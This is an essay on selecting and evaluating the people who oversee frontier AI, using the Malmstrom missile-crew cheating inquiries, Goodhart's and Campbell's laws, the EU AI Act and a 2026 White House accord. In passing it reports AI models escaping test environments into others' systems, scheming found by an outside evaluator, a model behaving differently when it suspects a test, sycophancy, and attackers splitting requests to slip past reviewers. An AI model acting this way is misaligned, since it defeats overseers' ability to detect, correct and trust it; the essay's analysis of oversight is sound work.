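# Keeping the people who oversee AI reliable: lessons from nuclear-force screening, testing and the Malmstrom cheating inquiries

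## Who oversees frontier AI, and how an evaluation of them can turn perverse

In human oversight of AI, people called overseers check what an AI system does, or whether it is safe to use, and have some power to raise an alarm or stop it. At the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, software does most of the initial review. Automated monitors, many of them AI models themselves, scan far more activity than any staff could. People review what the monitors flag and decide whether to release a model.

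A company that depends on overseers has to select, evaluate, monitor and reward them, and any of these can backfire. The American nuclear forces have the longest record of trying, having screened and tested the people who handle their weapons for decades. In 2014 the Air Force implicated about 100 missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base, Montana, in cheating on tests they could have passed honestly.

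### The work that overseers do

Some overseers review flagged activity. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic's staff noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and investigated it for about ten days. They concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the agent to attack roughly thirty organisations. They banned accounts as they found them and notified victims. According to Anthropic's report that November, the attackers had split their work into small requests that each looked innocent on its own, so a reviewer had to see the pattern across them.

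Others run safety tests and interpret the results, and the interpretation is often harder. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), the document that accompanied the model's release, describes tests of whether the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The results did not show that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold, but staff could not rule it out. Anthropic released the model under its stricter safeguards as a precaution, a decision the testers could not check against an answer key.

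A small group usually makes release decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reads reports on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

When something goes wrong, overseers must establish what the model touched and decide whom to tell and which tests to halt. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents.

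Outside evaluators also do some of the checking. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, found so much scheming in an early version of Claude Opus 4 that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic published the advice in the system card and released a later version after further training.

These jobs happen on different timescales. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, where a person corrects or halts a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, where people study behaviour in aggregate and retrain or redesign the system. They add a compliance layer, which enforces regulations and contracts. A reviewer of flagged activity works mostly in real time. The people who interpret tests or trace an incident do systemic work, and their mistakes may take months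 to surface.

Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, which arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. An effective overseer has the power to intervene, knows enough to see when to do so, is in command of herself (not exhausted or drunk), and wants to do the job properly. The last condition is the one that a badly designed assessment can damage, even in someone who arrived with all four.

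### What the rules ask of overseers

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those built into certain regulated products and those put to listed uses such as recruitment or border control. Article 14 binds the provider, the company that builds the system. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a way that lets its overseers understand its capacities and limits, monitor it well enough to catch anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately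 confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though European or national law can lift that rule for police, migration, border and asylum work.

Article 26 binds the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer's central duty, as stated on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Beyond that, the deployer may organise its own resources as it likes. Neither article specifies how to establish that an overseer is competent or how many problems a competent overseer should catch.

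Neither applies yet. Both were due on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A milder duty, already in force, requires providers and deployers to take measures to support "AI literacy" among the staff who operate their systems, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

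Even in 2028, these articles will cover only some of the overseers described above. They apply to particular uses of AI, such as a hospital's diagnostic tool or an employer's system for screening applicants. Reviewers inside a frontier lab who read the logs of the company's own coding agents will mostly not be covered.

The American agreement covers the labs themselves, but it is only a promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the two-page White House accord, which commits each company to four layers of control. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. First, companies are to run internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, with attention to cyber, biological and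 chemical threats. Second, they must "empower an internal team" to check that those controls work and that someone fixes any faults. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board is to oversee the other three layers and receive reports from each.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they then agreed:

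| What each company has agreed to do | By |
| --- | --- |
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

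The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Elon Musk signed in September for xAI; the December statement lists SpaceX). In the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting (last row), which is weaker than committing to hold it. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing anything.

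No law backs the accord, either. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, reported that day that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. That freedom extends to the choice of overseers, because the four layers call for a team, an auditor and a committee but set no standard for the people in them. A company could meet the December deadline whether or not those people were well qualified.

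The rules address only two of the four conditions that Faas and colleagues use. The European articles cover power and knowledge in some detail, and the accord covers power in a phrase. None of them provides for whether the overseer is fit to work on a given day, or whether her employer has given her a reason to overlook problems. Companies will have to settle those matters themselves, and they will probably use the usual management tools of tests, scores and targets.

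### How an evaluation turns perverse

A staff evaluation is perverse when it rewards behaviour that conflicts with the evaluation's purpose. Two observations from the 1970s explain how this happens without anyone intending it.

Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, made his in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. Central banks had noticed that certain measures of the money supply moved in step with the wider economy, and they tried to steer the economy by controlling those measures. Goodhart remarked that any such statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The regularity had reflected how banks and borrowers behaved while nobody was pushing on the number. Once the authorities pushed, banks and borrowers changed what they did. (The slogan about measures and targets that often goes under Goodhart's name is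 a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.)

Writing about social programmes in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more heavily officials use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". The indicator will also tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, a school scheme in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' test gains, and the contractors taught the test items. In another, police officers in Washington, under political pressure to cut crime, recorded offences in less serious categories.

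Goodhart's claim is about a manager losing information that a number used to provide, while Campbell's second clause is about the work itself. If a review desk's scores merely become meaningless, the company has wasted some money but is about as safe as before. If the reviewers start avoiding difficult cases because those cases hurt their scores, the company is less safe than it would have been without scores.

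Oversight is especially exposed to both, because nobody can observe its product directly. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A harm that did not happen leaves no record, and if such harm was rare anyway, a year without it is little evidence of how well the overseers did their job. So managers measure proxies, such as alerts closed, response times or exam marks. Each of these may track good oversight tolerably well until promotions depend on it.

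Suppose a lab gives its reviewers a monthly exam on which cases they must escalate, and also counts the errors each reviewer logs. The reviewers can respond in four ways.

They can get better at the job, as the manager hopes. They study the rules and go back over cases that puzzled them, and their marks rise because their judgement has improved.

They can also learn the exam. Trainers notice that certain kinds of question come up every month and narrow the training to fit. Nobody has broken a rule and everything the reviewers learn is true, but marks now rise faster than ability, and whatever the exam leaves out gets less attention than before.

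Or they can cheat by sharing the answers, which raises their marks but not their ability. Cheating also does harm that doesn't show up in the marks, because it gives everyone who takes part, or who knows and stays silent, a secret to protect. People whose job is to raise alarms should not have such a secret. Cheating is the extreme case of score-gaming, which means raising a measured score without raising the ability or care it is meant to measure.

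Concealment, by contrast, protects a score by leaving out whatever would lower it. For example, a reviewer might realise on Thursday that an alert she closed on Tuesday was real, but not reopen it. A colleague who has stopped sleeping might tell no one. The team's recorded error count stays low, as it would if the team were very good.

A manager cannot tell from better marks alone whether they come from study, drill or a leaked answer sheet. Only a check that nobody had the chance to prepare for will separate them. The remedies also differ. Varying the questions helps against drilling, and guarding the papers helps against leaks. Neither addresses the alert from Tuesday, and a harsher penalty for errors would make it less likely that anyone hears of it.

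Organisations can let good test results override sound judgement even when nobody cheats. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with almost anything. The company began withdrawing it within days. Its unusually frank account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, reports that the standard tests and user trials looked good, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results, and later called that the wrong decision. This was not strictly a perverse evaluation, because the results measured the model and not the staff. But if OpenAI had also graded its expert testers on how often they agreed with the user trials, those with doubts might not have voiced them.

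A small exercise by Faas and colleagues suggests how easily a crude measure of everyday review work could go wrong. They asked four groups with backgrounds in psychology or computer science to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for two exercises of 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with selective approaches, such as learning where the AI was weak and looking there, or concentrating on borderline grades. Some picked the tests that were easy and pleasant to mark. The study was about designing better interfaces and did not measure who caught the most errors, so it doesn't show which approach works best. Still, a manager who counted answers checked would reward the method that participants thought poor, as well as the habit of picking easy tests.

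### Why missile crews, and where the comparison is weak

Missileers are the US Air Force officers who stand watch over the country's land-based nuclear missiles. They work in pairs in underground control centres across the northern plains, normally for 24 hours at a stretch, and each pair has primary charge of ten missiles. They spend most of a shift monitoring equipment, handling maintenance and security, and practising for a launch order, which both officers would have to carry out together. No crew has ever received a real one. The Air Force therefore cannot judge its missileers by results, and has relied instead on exams, simulator rides, inspections, and the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), the military's scheme for certifying, and continuously judging, the fitness of people who work with nuclear weapons. The case is useful to anyone managing AI overseers because it involves capable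 people in a job where failure would be catastrophic and success is invisible, and their employer measured them intensively for decades. Investigators with access to the people and the records also documented how that measurement went wrong.

The comparison has limits, though, and some of them are serious.

Missileers follow fixed procedures, and their technical manual has a right answer for nearly any situation an examiner can describe. The staff who interpreted the weapons tests on Claude Opus 4 had no such manual, and two competent people could have read the same results differently. A lab that copied the Air Force's exams would end up testing mainly rules and reporting steps, because those have right answers, and might then mistake high marks for good judgement.

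Frontier AI systems also change faster than missiles. The Minuteman III has been in service since 1970, whereas a frontier lab may replace its leading model several times a year and alter the surrounding software every month, so an overseer's knowledge becomes outdated even if she forgets nothing. A model may also behave differently under inspection, which a missile does not. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) reports that the model's output during tests sometimes included remarks that it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed its internal representations of that idea, it behaved worse in some of the tests. An overseer can therefore follow every procedure correctly and still reach a false conclusion about the model, which makes it hard to judge afterwards whether she performed badly.

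"Reliable" does not mean quite the same thing in a missile force and an AI lab. The Air Force wants missileers to carry out valid orders promptly, do nothing without one, and keep their opinions of the orders to themselves. A lab needs overseers who will object when their superiors would rather they did not. Selecting for steadiness and compliance may therefore suit a launch crew but put the wrong person on a release committee.

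AI overseers also work under different employment terms from missileers. Missileers are commissioned officers under military law. They owe years of service, and their commanders can order them on shift or punish them. AI overseers are private employees who can resign, often to join a competitor. A lab that tried to impose the more intrusive parts of the nuclear regime would lose people, perhaps the best ones first. The freedom to leave also has a benefit, since someone with other offers is harder to pressure, at least if most of her wealth is not tied up in the company's shares.

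The most worrying difference is the employer's interest. The Air Force makes no money from a launch. Its commanders have faced pressure to keep officers on duty, because they still have to fill the shift of anyone they remove, but that pressure affects who stands watch, not whether to fire. A lab makes money by releasing models, and the most important finding its overseers can make is that it should wait. Competition adds to the pressure to release. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its own safeguard requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. In such a company, an evaluation of overseers can turn perverse even without an exam, if the people who delay releases find over a few years that they are not the ones who get promoted.

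The labs have one advantage over the Air Force because AI overseers deal with real cases every day, and the truth about some of those cases comes out later. A lab can go back to the alerts its reviewers closed and count how many they should have escalated. Missileers rehearse for a launch order that has never come, so the Air Force could not check their performance this way on the task that mattered most. This is partly why it relied so heavily on exams.

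## What happened at Malmstrom and what the inquiries concluded

In 2013 every missileer took three written tests a month, each of about 30 questions, and also practised procedures in a simulator. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the Air Force's land-based missiles and bombers, described this routine in the *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). The tests covered missile safety, code handling and launch procedures, according to former officers whose account Gawker took from the McClatchy news service. The pass mark was 90 per cent, so an officer could miss three questions out of 30. Anyone who missed more had to retrain and pass a retest before going back on shift.

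The Air Force meant these monthly tests only to keep knowledge fresh between the separate evaluations that qualified people for the job for 12 months at a time. *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016), a master's thesis by a serving officer that quotes the official investigation at length, explains that leaders and crews came to treat the tests as a monthly certification instead.

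Officers also came to believe that they had to score 100 per cent. Deborah Lee James, the new Secretary of the Air Force, toured the missile bases in January 2014 and heard this at every one. She said in the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing in the Pentagon Briefing Room by Secretary James* (2014) that crews thought of 90 or 95 per cent as failure because commanders were using the scores as "a top differentiator, if not the sole differentiator" to decide promotions. In March she said more narrowly that scores had been the sole differentiator in some cases.

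Test scores mattered early in a career. A strong missileer could hope to become an instructor and work two underground shifts a month instead of eight, according to the Welch–Harvey review of US nuclear forces, which the Department of Defense (2014) received that June. An officer who failed a monthly test would probably not become an instructor, and an instructor who failed one could lose the post. Commanders had little else to rank people by, and, as Fujii-Takamoto points out, a 99 per cent average is easier to defend than a personal impression. None of the commanders investigators interviewed admitted demanding high scores, though they said other leaders did.

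Expecting perfect scores was unreasonable. Suppose an officer has a 95 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, and that her answers are independent. She will pass about 94 per cent of 30-question papers but get a perfect score on only about one in five. Her chance of three perfect papers in the same month is about 1 per cent. A commander who ranked competent officers by how often they scored 100 was therefore ranking them partly by luck and, if some had the answers in advance, partly by who had cheated.

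### How the answers circulated

Four junior officers ran the exchange, and investigators called them "the librarians", according to *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (Burns, 2014). They and others texted answers, some as photographs, and one message included a picture of a classified answer. Officers could bring their phones into the testing areas, a risk their commanders had not considered. Some officers took part once and others many times.

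The Air Force first dated the cheating to August and September 2013. Forensic work on the phones then found traces of it from November 2011 to November 2013. In those two years nobody reported it and no inspector noticed it. The wing at Malmstrom, the unit that runs the base's 150 missiles, failed a nuclear safety and security inspection in August 2013. It then received a perfect score in a more limited inspection from 21 to 24 October, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, while officers were still sharing answers.

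The Air Force Office of Special Investigations (OSI) discovered the cheating by accident during an inquiry into synthetic drugs. The inquiry began with two officers at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Their phones held messages to or from 11 officers, including two at Malmstrom, at six other bases, according to the Associated Press report in the Observer-Reporter, *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*. (Wilson put the number of Malmstrom missileers in the drug inquiry at three.) Agents found test answers when they searched the Malmstrom officers' phones for evidence about drugs, and the Air Force announced the discovery on 15 January 2014.

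### How many officers, and what they did

The Air Force published several totals over the next ten weeks. They differ because the inquiry was growing and because OSI was handing most cases to the officers' own commanders and keeping the more serious ones.

| Number | Date in 2014 | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 34 | 15 January | One officer who sent answers, 16 who received them from that officer, and 17 who came forward |
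| 92 | 30 January | Officers suspected of cheating, or of knowing about it and saying nothing |
| 98 | 26 February | Cases in the Commander-Directed Investigation's report: OSI kept 10 and passed on 88 |
| 79 | 26 February | Cases among the 88 that the evidence supported |
| 9 | 26 February | Cases among the 88 that the evidence did not support |
| 100 | 27 March | All officers implicated so far: 91 under their commanders' authority and 9 under OSI's |

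After the February report, the commanders' share rose from 88 to 91 officers and OSI's fell from 10 to nine. Subtracting the nine cleared officers from the 91 leaves 82, the number Burns gives for officers facing discipline. Some press accounts also give 91 as the number of officers implicated, but they probably got it by subtracting the nine cleared officers from the full 100. Malmstrom had roughly 200 missileers and the three missile wings together had about 500, so the inquiry covered about half the missileers at the base and a fifth of the whole force.

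Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* breaks down the 79 supported cases. Twenty-eight officers had both sent and received answers, four had only sent them, and 30 had received them. Nine had asked for answers and got them, and three had asked without success. The remaining five knew about the cheating and did not report it.

So 74 of the 79 had sent, received or sought answers. The 30 who received them are the hardest to judge, because a person can receive a text without asking for it. Wilson said in January that some recipients had deleted the material, and the published figures don't show how many used it in a test. The count of five understates how many people stayed silent, because the other 74 had not reported anything either. James said that things could have gone very differently if one person had spoken up.

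### Penalties

The Air Force decertified the 92 officers it had identified by the end of January, which took them off shift during the investigation. Their colleagues went from eight shifts a month to ten. In March, Wilson said penalties could range from a letter of counselling to a court-martial.

Most of the punishments were at the mild end of the range. Lowther (2015), in *A year later*, reported that 16 officers had received nonjudicial punishment, which a commander imposes without a trial. In these cases it included a reprimand and loss of pay. Most of the others received lesser administrative paperwork. One officer left the Air Force before the case was settled, and four cases were still open. Lowther, a researcher at an Air Force institute, had served on the investigating team.

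Ten leaders at Malmstrom lost their posts, although none of them had taken part in the cheating. The wing commander, Colonel Robert Stanley, who had been nominated for brigadier general days before the scandal broke, resigned and retired. Major General Jack Weinstein, who oversaw all three missile wings, removed nine others: the operations group commander and his deputy, the commanders of all three missile squadrons and of the support squadron that administered the tests, two squadron directors of operations, and the head of standards and evaluation. The nine received letters of admonishment or reprimand and moved to staff jobs.

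At the March briefing, reporters asked Wilson what these leaders had done wrong. He said they should have known what their crews were doing. One reporter pointed out that the same investigation blamed leaders for watching their crews too closely. Wilson replied that a commander could know what was happening in a squadron without directing everyone's actions, and that the Malmstrom commanders had managed this badly. The investigators also found fault with leaders above the wing, but the Air Force punished nobody at that level.

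### What the Commander-Directed Investigation found

Wilson ordered the Commander-Directed Investigation on 27 January and allowed it 30 days. He put it under Lieutenant General Mike Holmes, the deputy head of the Air Force's training command and so an outsider to the missile force. Holmes was to decide the cases that OSI passed on and examine how the force trained, tested and led its crews. His team visited all three missile wings (Malmstrom, F.E. Warren in Wyoming and Minot in North Dakota) and the training base at Vandenberg in California. They interviewed commanders, ran focus groups with crew commanders and their deputies, and surveyed missileers. They could not interview the four librarians, who had all hired lawyers at the outset.

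The team organised its findings around a model of accidents by the British psychologist James Reason. In this model, an organisation protects itself with several layers of safeguards, each of which has holes, like slices of Swiss cheese. An accident happens when the holes line up. The investigators therefore looked beyond the people who cheated and found many contributing conditions around them.

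They began with what they called a zero-defect culture. Senior leaders had told the force that perfection was the standard, and missileers concluded that any error could be reported to a general and end a career. Wilson accepted that the aim was unrealistic. Perfection was also unnecessary, because the missile system was designed to tolerate individual mistakes through redundancy and teamwork.

Inspections made this worse. The chain of command usually dismissed commanders whose units failed, so commanders wanted high test averages as proof that their people were ready. Crews were examined constantly, and an officer who admitted to a weak area was pointing out a fault to the examiners. The investigators reported that crews therefore regarded looking for their own errors as "counterproductive".

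The same fear led to micromanagement. Wilson gave the example of a lieutenant or captain at a launch site who would telephone the squadron or group commander for permission to make a decision the officer should have been able to make alone.

Missile squadrons also had a gap in rank. Almost all their officers were lieutenants and captains, mostly in their twenties, serving under one or two lieutenant colonels and very few majors. A former missile officer told Fujii-Takamoto that the juniors could outnumber their leaders by as much as 17 to one. Those leaders had typically spent 10 to 14 years in other work before returning to command, and they were busy with administration. The junior officers learned the job from each other, and the investigators found that they were loyal to each other rather than to the squadron's leadership or the organisation.

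The investigators particularly stressed that the missile wings no longer separated training from evaluation. Trainees need to make mistakes, but simulator sessions originally meant for practice had become evaluations, and a mistake in one could keep an officer off duty. The written tests also fitted the work badly. Missileers work in pairs but sat the tests alone, and a newly arrived deputy took the same test as an experienced crew commander. That discouraged deputies from asking questions and put pressure on crew commanders to help them pass.

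Many officers did not see such help as cheating, or could tell themselves it wasn't. According to the investigators, leaders pressed for high scores "while tacitly condoning" acts that would "take care of" junior officers who might fall short. Instructors at Vandenberg had led some students to expect help on tests once they reached their bases. Senior leaders took each test together before the crews did, to check that it was fair, and crews assumed leaders were helping each other.

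How much the leaders knew is still unclear. Officially, no commander took part in the cheating or knew about the particular forms it took. But the Observer-Reporter noted that 60.2 per cent of the missileers surveyed agreed to some degree that their squadron leaders were aware of improper behaviour, and that another 10.4 per cent declined to answer. Some squadron and group leaders told the team that the cheating itself surprised them less than how it was done. These findings are compatible if the leaders knew about quiet help in the testing room but not about the text messages, in which case they would have known enough to intervene.

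### Whether the cheating stopped at Malmstrom

Wilson announced that the investigators had found no evidence of cheating at the other two missile bases. Reporters at the March briefing doubted, with good reason, that this settled the matter.

OSI had examined phones at Malmstrom, but nobody did so at F.E. Warren or Minot. Holmes's team talked to leaders and focus groups at those two bases, and Wilson asked every crew member in the force to declare any "potentially disqualifying information", including knowledge of shared test material. Missileers already had a duty to disclose such information under the Personnel Reliability Program. Nobody outside Malmstrom declared anything, but an officer who did so would have been confessing to misconduct for which the Air Force was then decertifying dozens of people. Every officer with something to declare had this same reason to hide it, so a hundred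 denials were not much stronger evidence than one.

When a reporter asked whether anyone had done forensic work at the other bases, Wilson said that people had rights and that investigators had followed the evidence. He said they would have pursued any lead from a Malmstrom phone to another base. But each wing wrote its own tests, so a missileer at Minot faced different questions from one at Malmstrom and had no use for Malmstrom's answers. If each base had had its own cheating ring, the phones at Malmstrom might have held no evidence of the others.

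Wilson also cited a new test given during a January inspection at Minot, which 99 per cent of crew members had passed. A reporter pointed out that this was evidence that they knew the material, not that nobody had cheated in the past.

Former missileers gave a different account. In March, NPR (2014) spoke to eight whose service spanned decades, and seven admitted to some kind of cheating. That July, NPR (2014) reported former officers' accounts of cheating at F.E. Warren. Officers interviewed for Time's *High Plains Grifters* called cheating rampant. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the early 1970s, told the Center for Public Integrity that he knew nobody who had not cheated on the exams, "including myself".

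This testimony has weaknesses. Several witnesses were anonymous, journalists did not choose them at random, and most were describing earlier years. By then, Blair led a group that wanted to abolish the missiles. Still, most of the witnesses were admitting their own misconduct and had little to gain from it.

The best evidence that Malmstrom was different is the survey, in which its missileers reported significantly less confidence in the fairness and integrity of their tests than those at the other bases. But the investigators surveyed them after the scandal had become public, when Malmstrom officers had less left to hide. The focus groups found similar attitudes to testing at all three bases. Some missileers at F.E. Warren and Minot had probably also helped each other on tests. Whether anyone there had organised it on Malmstrom's scale is unknown, because nobody checked the one kind of source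 that had produced proof at Malmstrom.

### Four explanations

Wilson gave the simplest explanation himself. If the Air Force had removed the four librarians earlier, he told reporters in March, the incident would probably never have happened. He added that three of the four were also under investigation for drugs. (The report from Holmes's team, as Fujii-Takamoto summarises it, connects only one of them with drug use and three with sharing classified material.)

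The librarians help explain the scale of the cheating, since a few people with phones and plenty of answers can reach half a base, while an earlier generation could only help whoever was in the room. But 32 of the 79 officers had sent answers, so at least 28 officers besides the four librarians were passing them on. At least 12 had asked for answers, which suggests that demand did not depend on the suppliers. About three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants. Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer, told the Associated Press that the lieutenants had more likely adopted standards they found when they arrived.

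In January James called the affair a failure of integrity by certain airmen, and the Welch–Harvey review agreed that pressure did not excuse them. A reporter said in March that all the talk of perfectionism sounded almost like an excuse for the cheats. That objection has some merit. Around half of Malmstrom's missileers worked under the same commanders and sat the same tests, and the investigators did not implicate them, so the officers who cheated could have done otherwise.

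Individual character explains little about why so many officers cheated, though. Integrity may explain which of them gave in to the pressure, but not why the pressure was so great. The accused came from the Air Force Academy, university training programmes and the school for graduates, which are the three usual routes to becoming an officer. The investigators found no conclusive evidence that any of these had failed to teach honesty. It is also unlikely that the Air Force had assigned its dishonest lieutenants to Malmstrom by chance.

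Fujii-Takamoto argues that the investigators stopped too soon, blaming the missile force's current leaders for a problem that nearly 25 years of "benign neglect" had produced. Lowther gives a similar account. In 1992 the Air Force disbanded Strategic Air Command, which had run the bombers and missiles throughout the Cold War, and gave the missiles to a command concerned with combat aircraft. A year later it moved them to one concerned with space. It merged the missile and space careers, and ambitious officers learned to get out of missiles. Budget cuts removed the mid-level officers who might have guided the lieutenants. Crews drove for up to three hours to their launch centres in vehicles with more than 200,000 miles on them, and worked among equipment from the 1960s.

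Serious errors followed. In 2007, airmen at Minot mistakenly loaded nuclear weapons onto a bomber, which then flew across the country. In 2008, the Air Force found that it had sent nuclear-related parts to Taiwan. It responded with more frequent and harsher inspections. Current and former officers told Lowther that this pressure on an understaffed force had helped motivate the cheating.

Neglect is a good explanation for the rank gap and for officers' eagerness to leave the crews, both of which made test scores matter more. But the cheating may predate the neglect. If Blair and the other veterans are right, missileers were already cheating under Strategic Air Command, when the country took their work seriously and funded it. Fujii-Takamoto himself traces the demand for perfection and the constant inspections to that command. So neglect probably made an existing problem worse.

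Within two days of the January announcement, the Air Force gave about 500 missileers a new test that headquarters had written. The average score was 95 per cent, and all but 22 people passed. Lowther concludes that no one had cheated in order to pass. The results support that conclusion for the group but do not quite prove it for every individual, because 22 people failed and the Air Force did not publish separate results for the officers under suspicion. Most of those who cheated did so to turn a pass into a perfect score, a difference of a question or two that mattered only because of how commanders used the scores.

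A reporter asked James in January what the point of the test was if so many people could cheat on it with no effect on their fitness for the job. She answered that the retest had given her confidence in the crews. It could do so because nobody had the answers beforehand. Cheating had made the monthly scores unreliable as evidence of competence, but commanders had kept using them to decide promotions.

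The strongest support for this explanation comes from another service. In early 2014 the Navy discovered cheating at its nuclear training unit in Charleston, South Carolina, where sailors qualify to instruct others on reactors. The Welch–Harvey review compared the cases. The sailors' careers also depended on an exam, although they had not been through the missile force's decades of neglect and had no connection with the four librarians. They needed the qualification to advance to chief petty officer, and some had moved their families and bought houses in Charleston to obtain it. The reviewers found that in both services a test meant to measure whether someone could do a task had become a "career-defining" event. They also found that people who cared a lot about passing a test but saw little validity in its purpose placed less value on taking it honestly.

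Two cases are not many, and other high-stakes exams do not lead half the candidates to cheat. Malmstrom also had a tradition of missileers helping one another, phones in the testing areas, and leaders who preferred not to ask. James thought proctoring was the easiest problem to fix. She said that if cheating were the only concern, the Air Force could put more supervisors in the classrooms and "be done with it". The Air Force did change who wrote the tests and how it supervised them. Soon after the investigation, it also stopped recording scores and marked the monthly tests pass or fail, so a missileer who got 27 questions right had nothing to gain from answering the other three correctly.

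## Screening overseers and judging their fitness for duty

Every missileer at Malmstrom had passed the Personnel Reliability Program, including the few whose drug case led agents to the cheating. The Air Force had reviewed their medical records, investigated their backgrounds and had a commander interview each of them. Their colleagues were required to report anything that cast doubt on their reliability, but for two years nobody reported the cheating.

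The programme may still have kept dangerous people away from the weapons, since nobody can measure the harm that rejected candidates would have done. But a lab that wants to screen its overseers should know which problems such a programme can detect and which it gives honest people a reason to hide.

### The Personnel Reliability Program step by step

The current rules are in the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), a manual that combines Defense Department requirements with the Air Force's additions. People hold "critical" posts if they have access to a weapon or the systems that command it, and the technical knowledge to misuse it, as missile crews do. People with access but not that knowledge, such as crane operators, hold "controlled" posts. Cooks and clerks in the same unit need no certification. Inspectors who have access need the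 same level of certification as the people they inspect. Commanders must keep the number of covered posts to a minimum and review the list every year.

At the end of 2016 the programme covered 10,603 people, according to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Air Force had 5,919 of them, the Navy 3,880, the Marine Corps 693 and the Army 111. Another 36,464 Air Force security staff came under a parallel scheme for people who carry weapons.

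Screening starts with a security clearance, Top Secret for a critical post and Secret for a controlled one. Medical staff read the candidate's health records and tell the commander about anything that could affect the candidate's reliability. The commander reads the candidate's personnel file, checks that she has the potential to do the job, and interviews her in person. The candidate also takes a drug test. People in certain command-and-control posts also face random polygraph tests.

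The commander, whom the manual calls the certifying official, then decides without a points score. The manual describes the decision as an "overall common sense judgment" and pairs each kind of worrying fact with circumstances that might excuse it. Unpaid debts, for example, count less against a candidate if a divorce or a lost job caused them, or if she is making an honest effort to repay. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) lists the few facts that rule a person out altogether, including dealing in illegal drugs, severe substance use disorder, and having ever taken a drug that can cause flashbacks. The list also includes the commander's own loss of confidence in the person, which gives the commander very wide discretion.

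After certification, the commander must keep observing each person. A missileer must still report anything that could impair her reliability, including medical or mental health treatment she receives off base or by video call. She must tell medical staff about her status before they treat her. She must also report any colleague who seems unreliable. Failure to do any of this can itself count as evidence of unreliability.

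When a doubt arises, the commander can suspend the person from nuclear duty without starting the process of removal. A suspension lasts up to three months, and the commander can extend it in three-month steps to a year. She can end it on any day once the reason for it has gone or she has dealt with the risk.

Decertification is much harder to undo. The commander gives written reasons within 15 working days, and a more senior officer reviews the case. If the reviewer agrees, the decision stays on the person's permanent record; otherwise, the Air Force destroys the file. To return, a decertified person needs approval from Air Force headquarters, requested through the whole chain of command, and must then repeat the full screening. Someone who lost certification because of an alcohol disorder must first complete intensive treatment and a year of aftercare.

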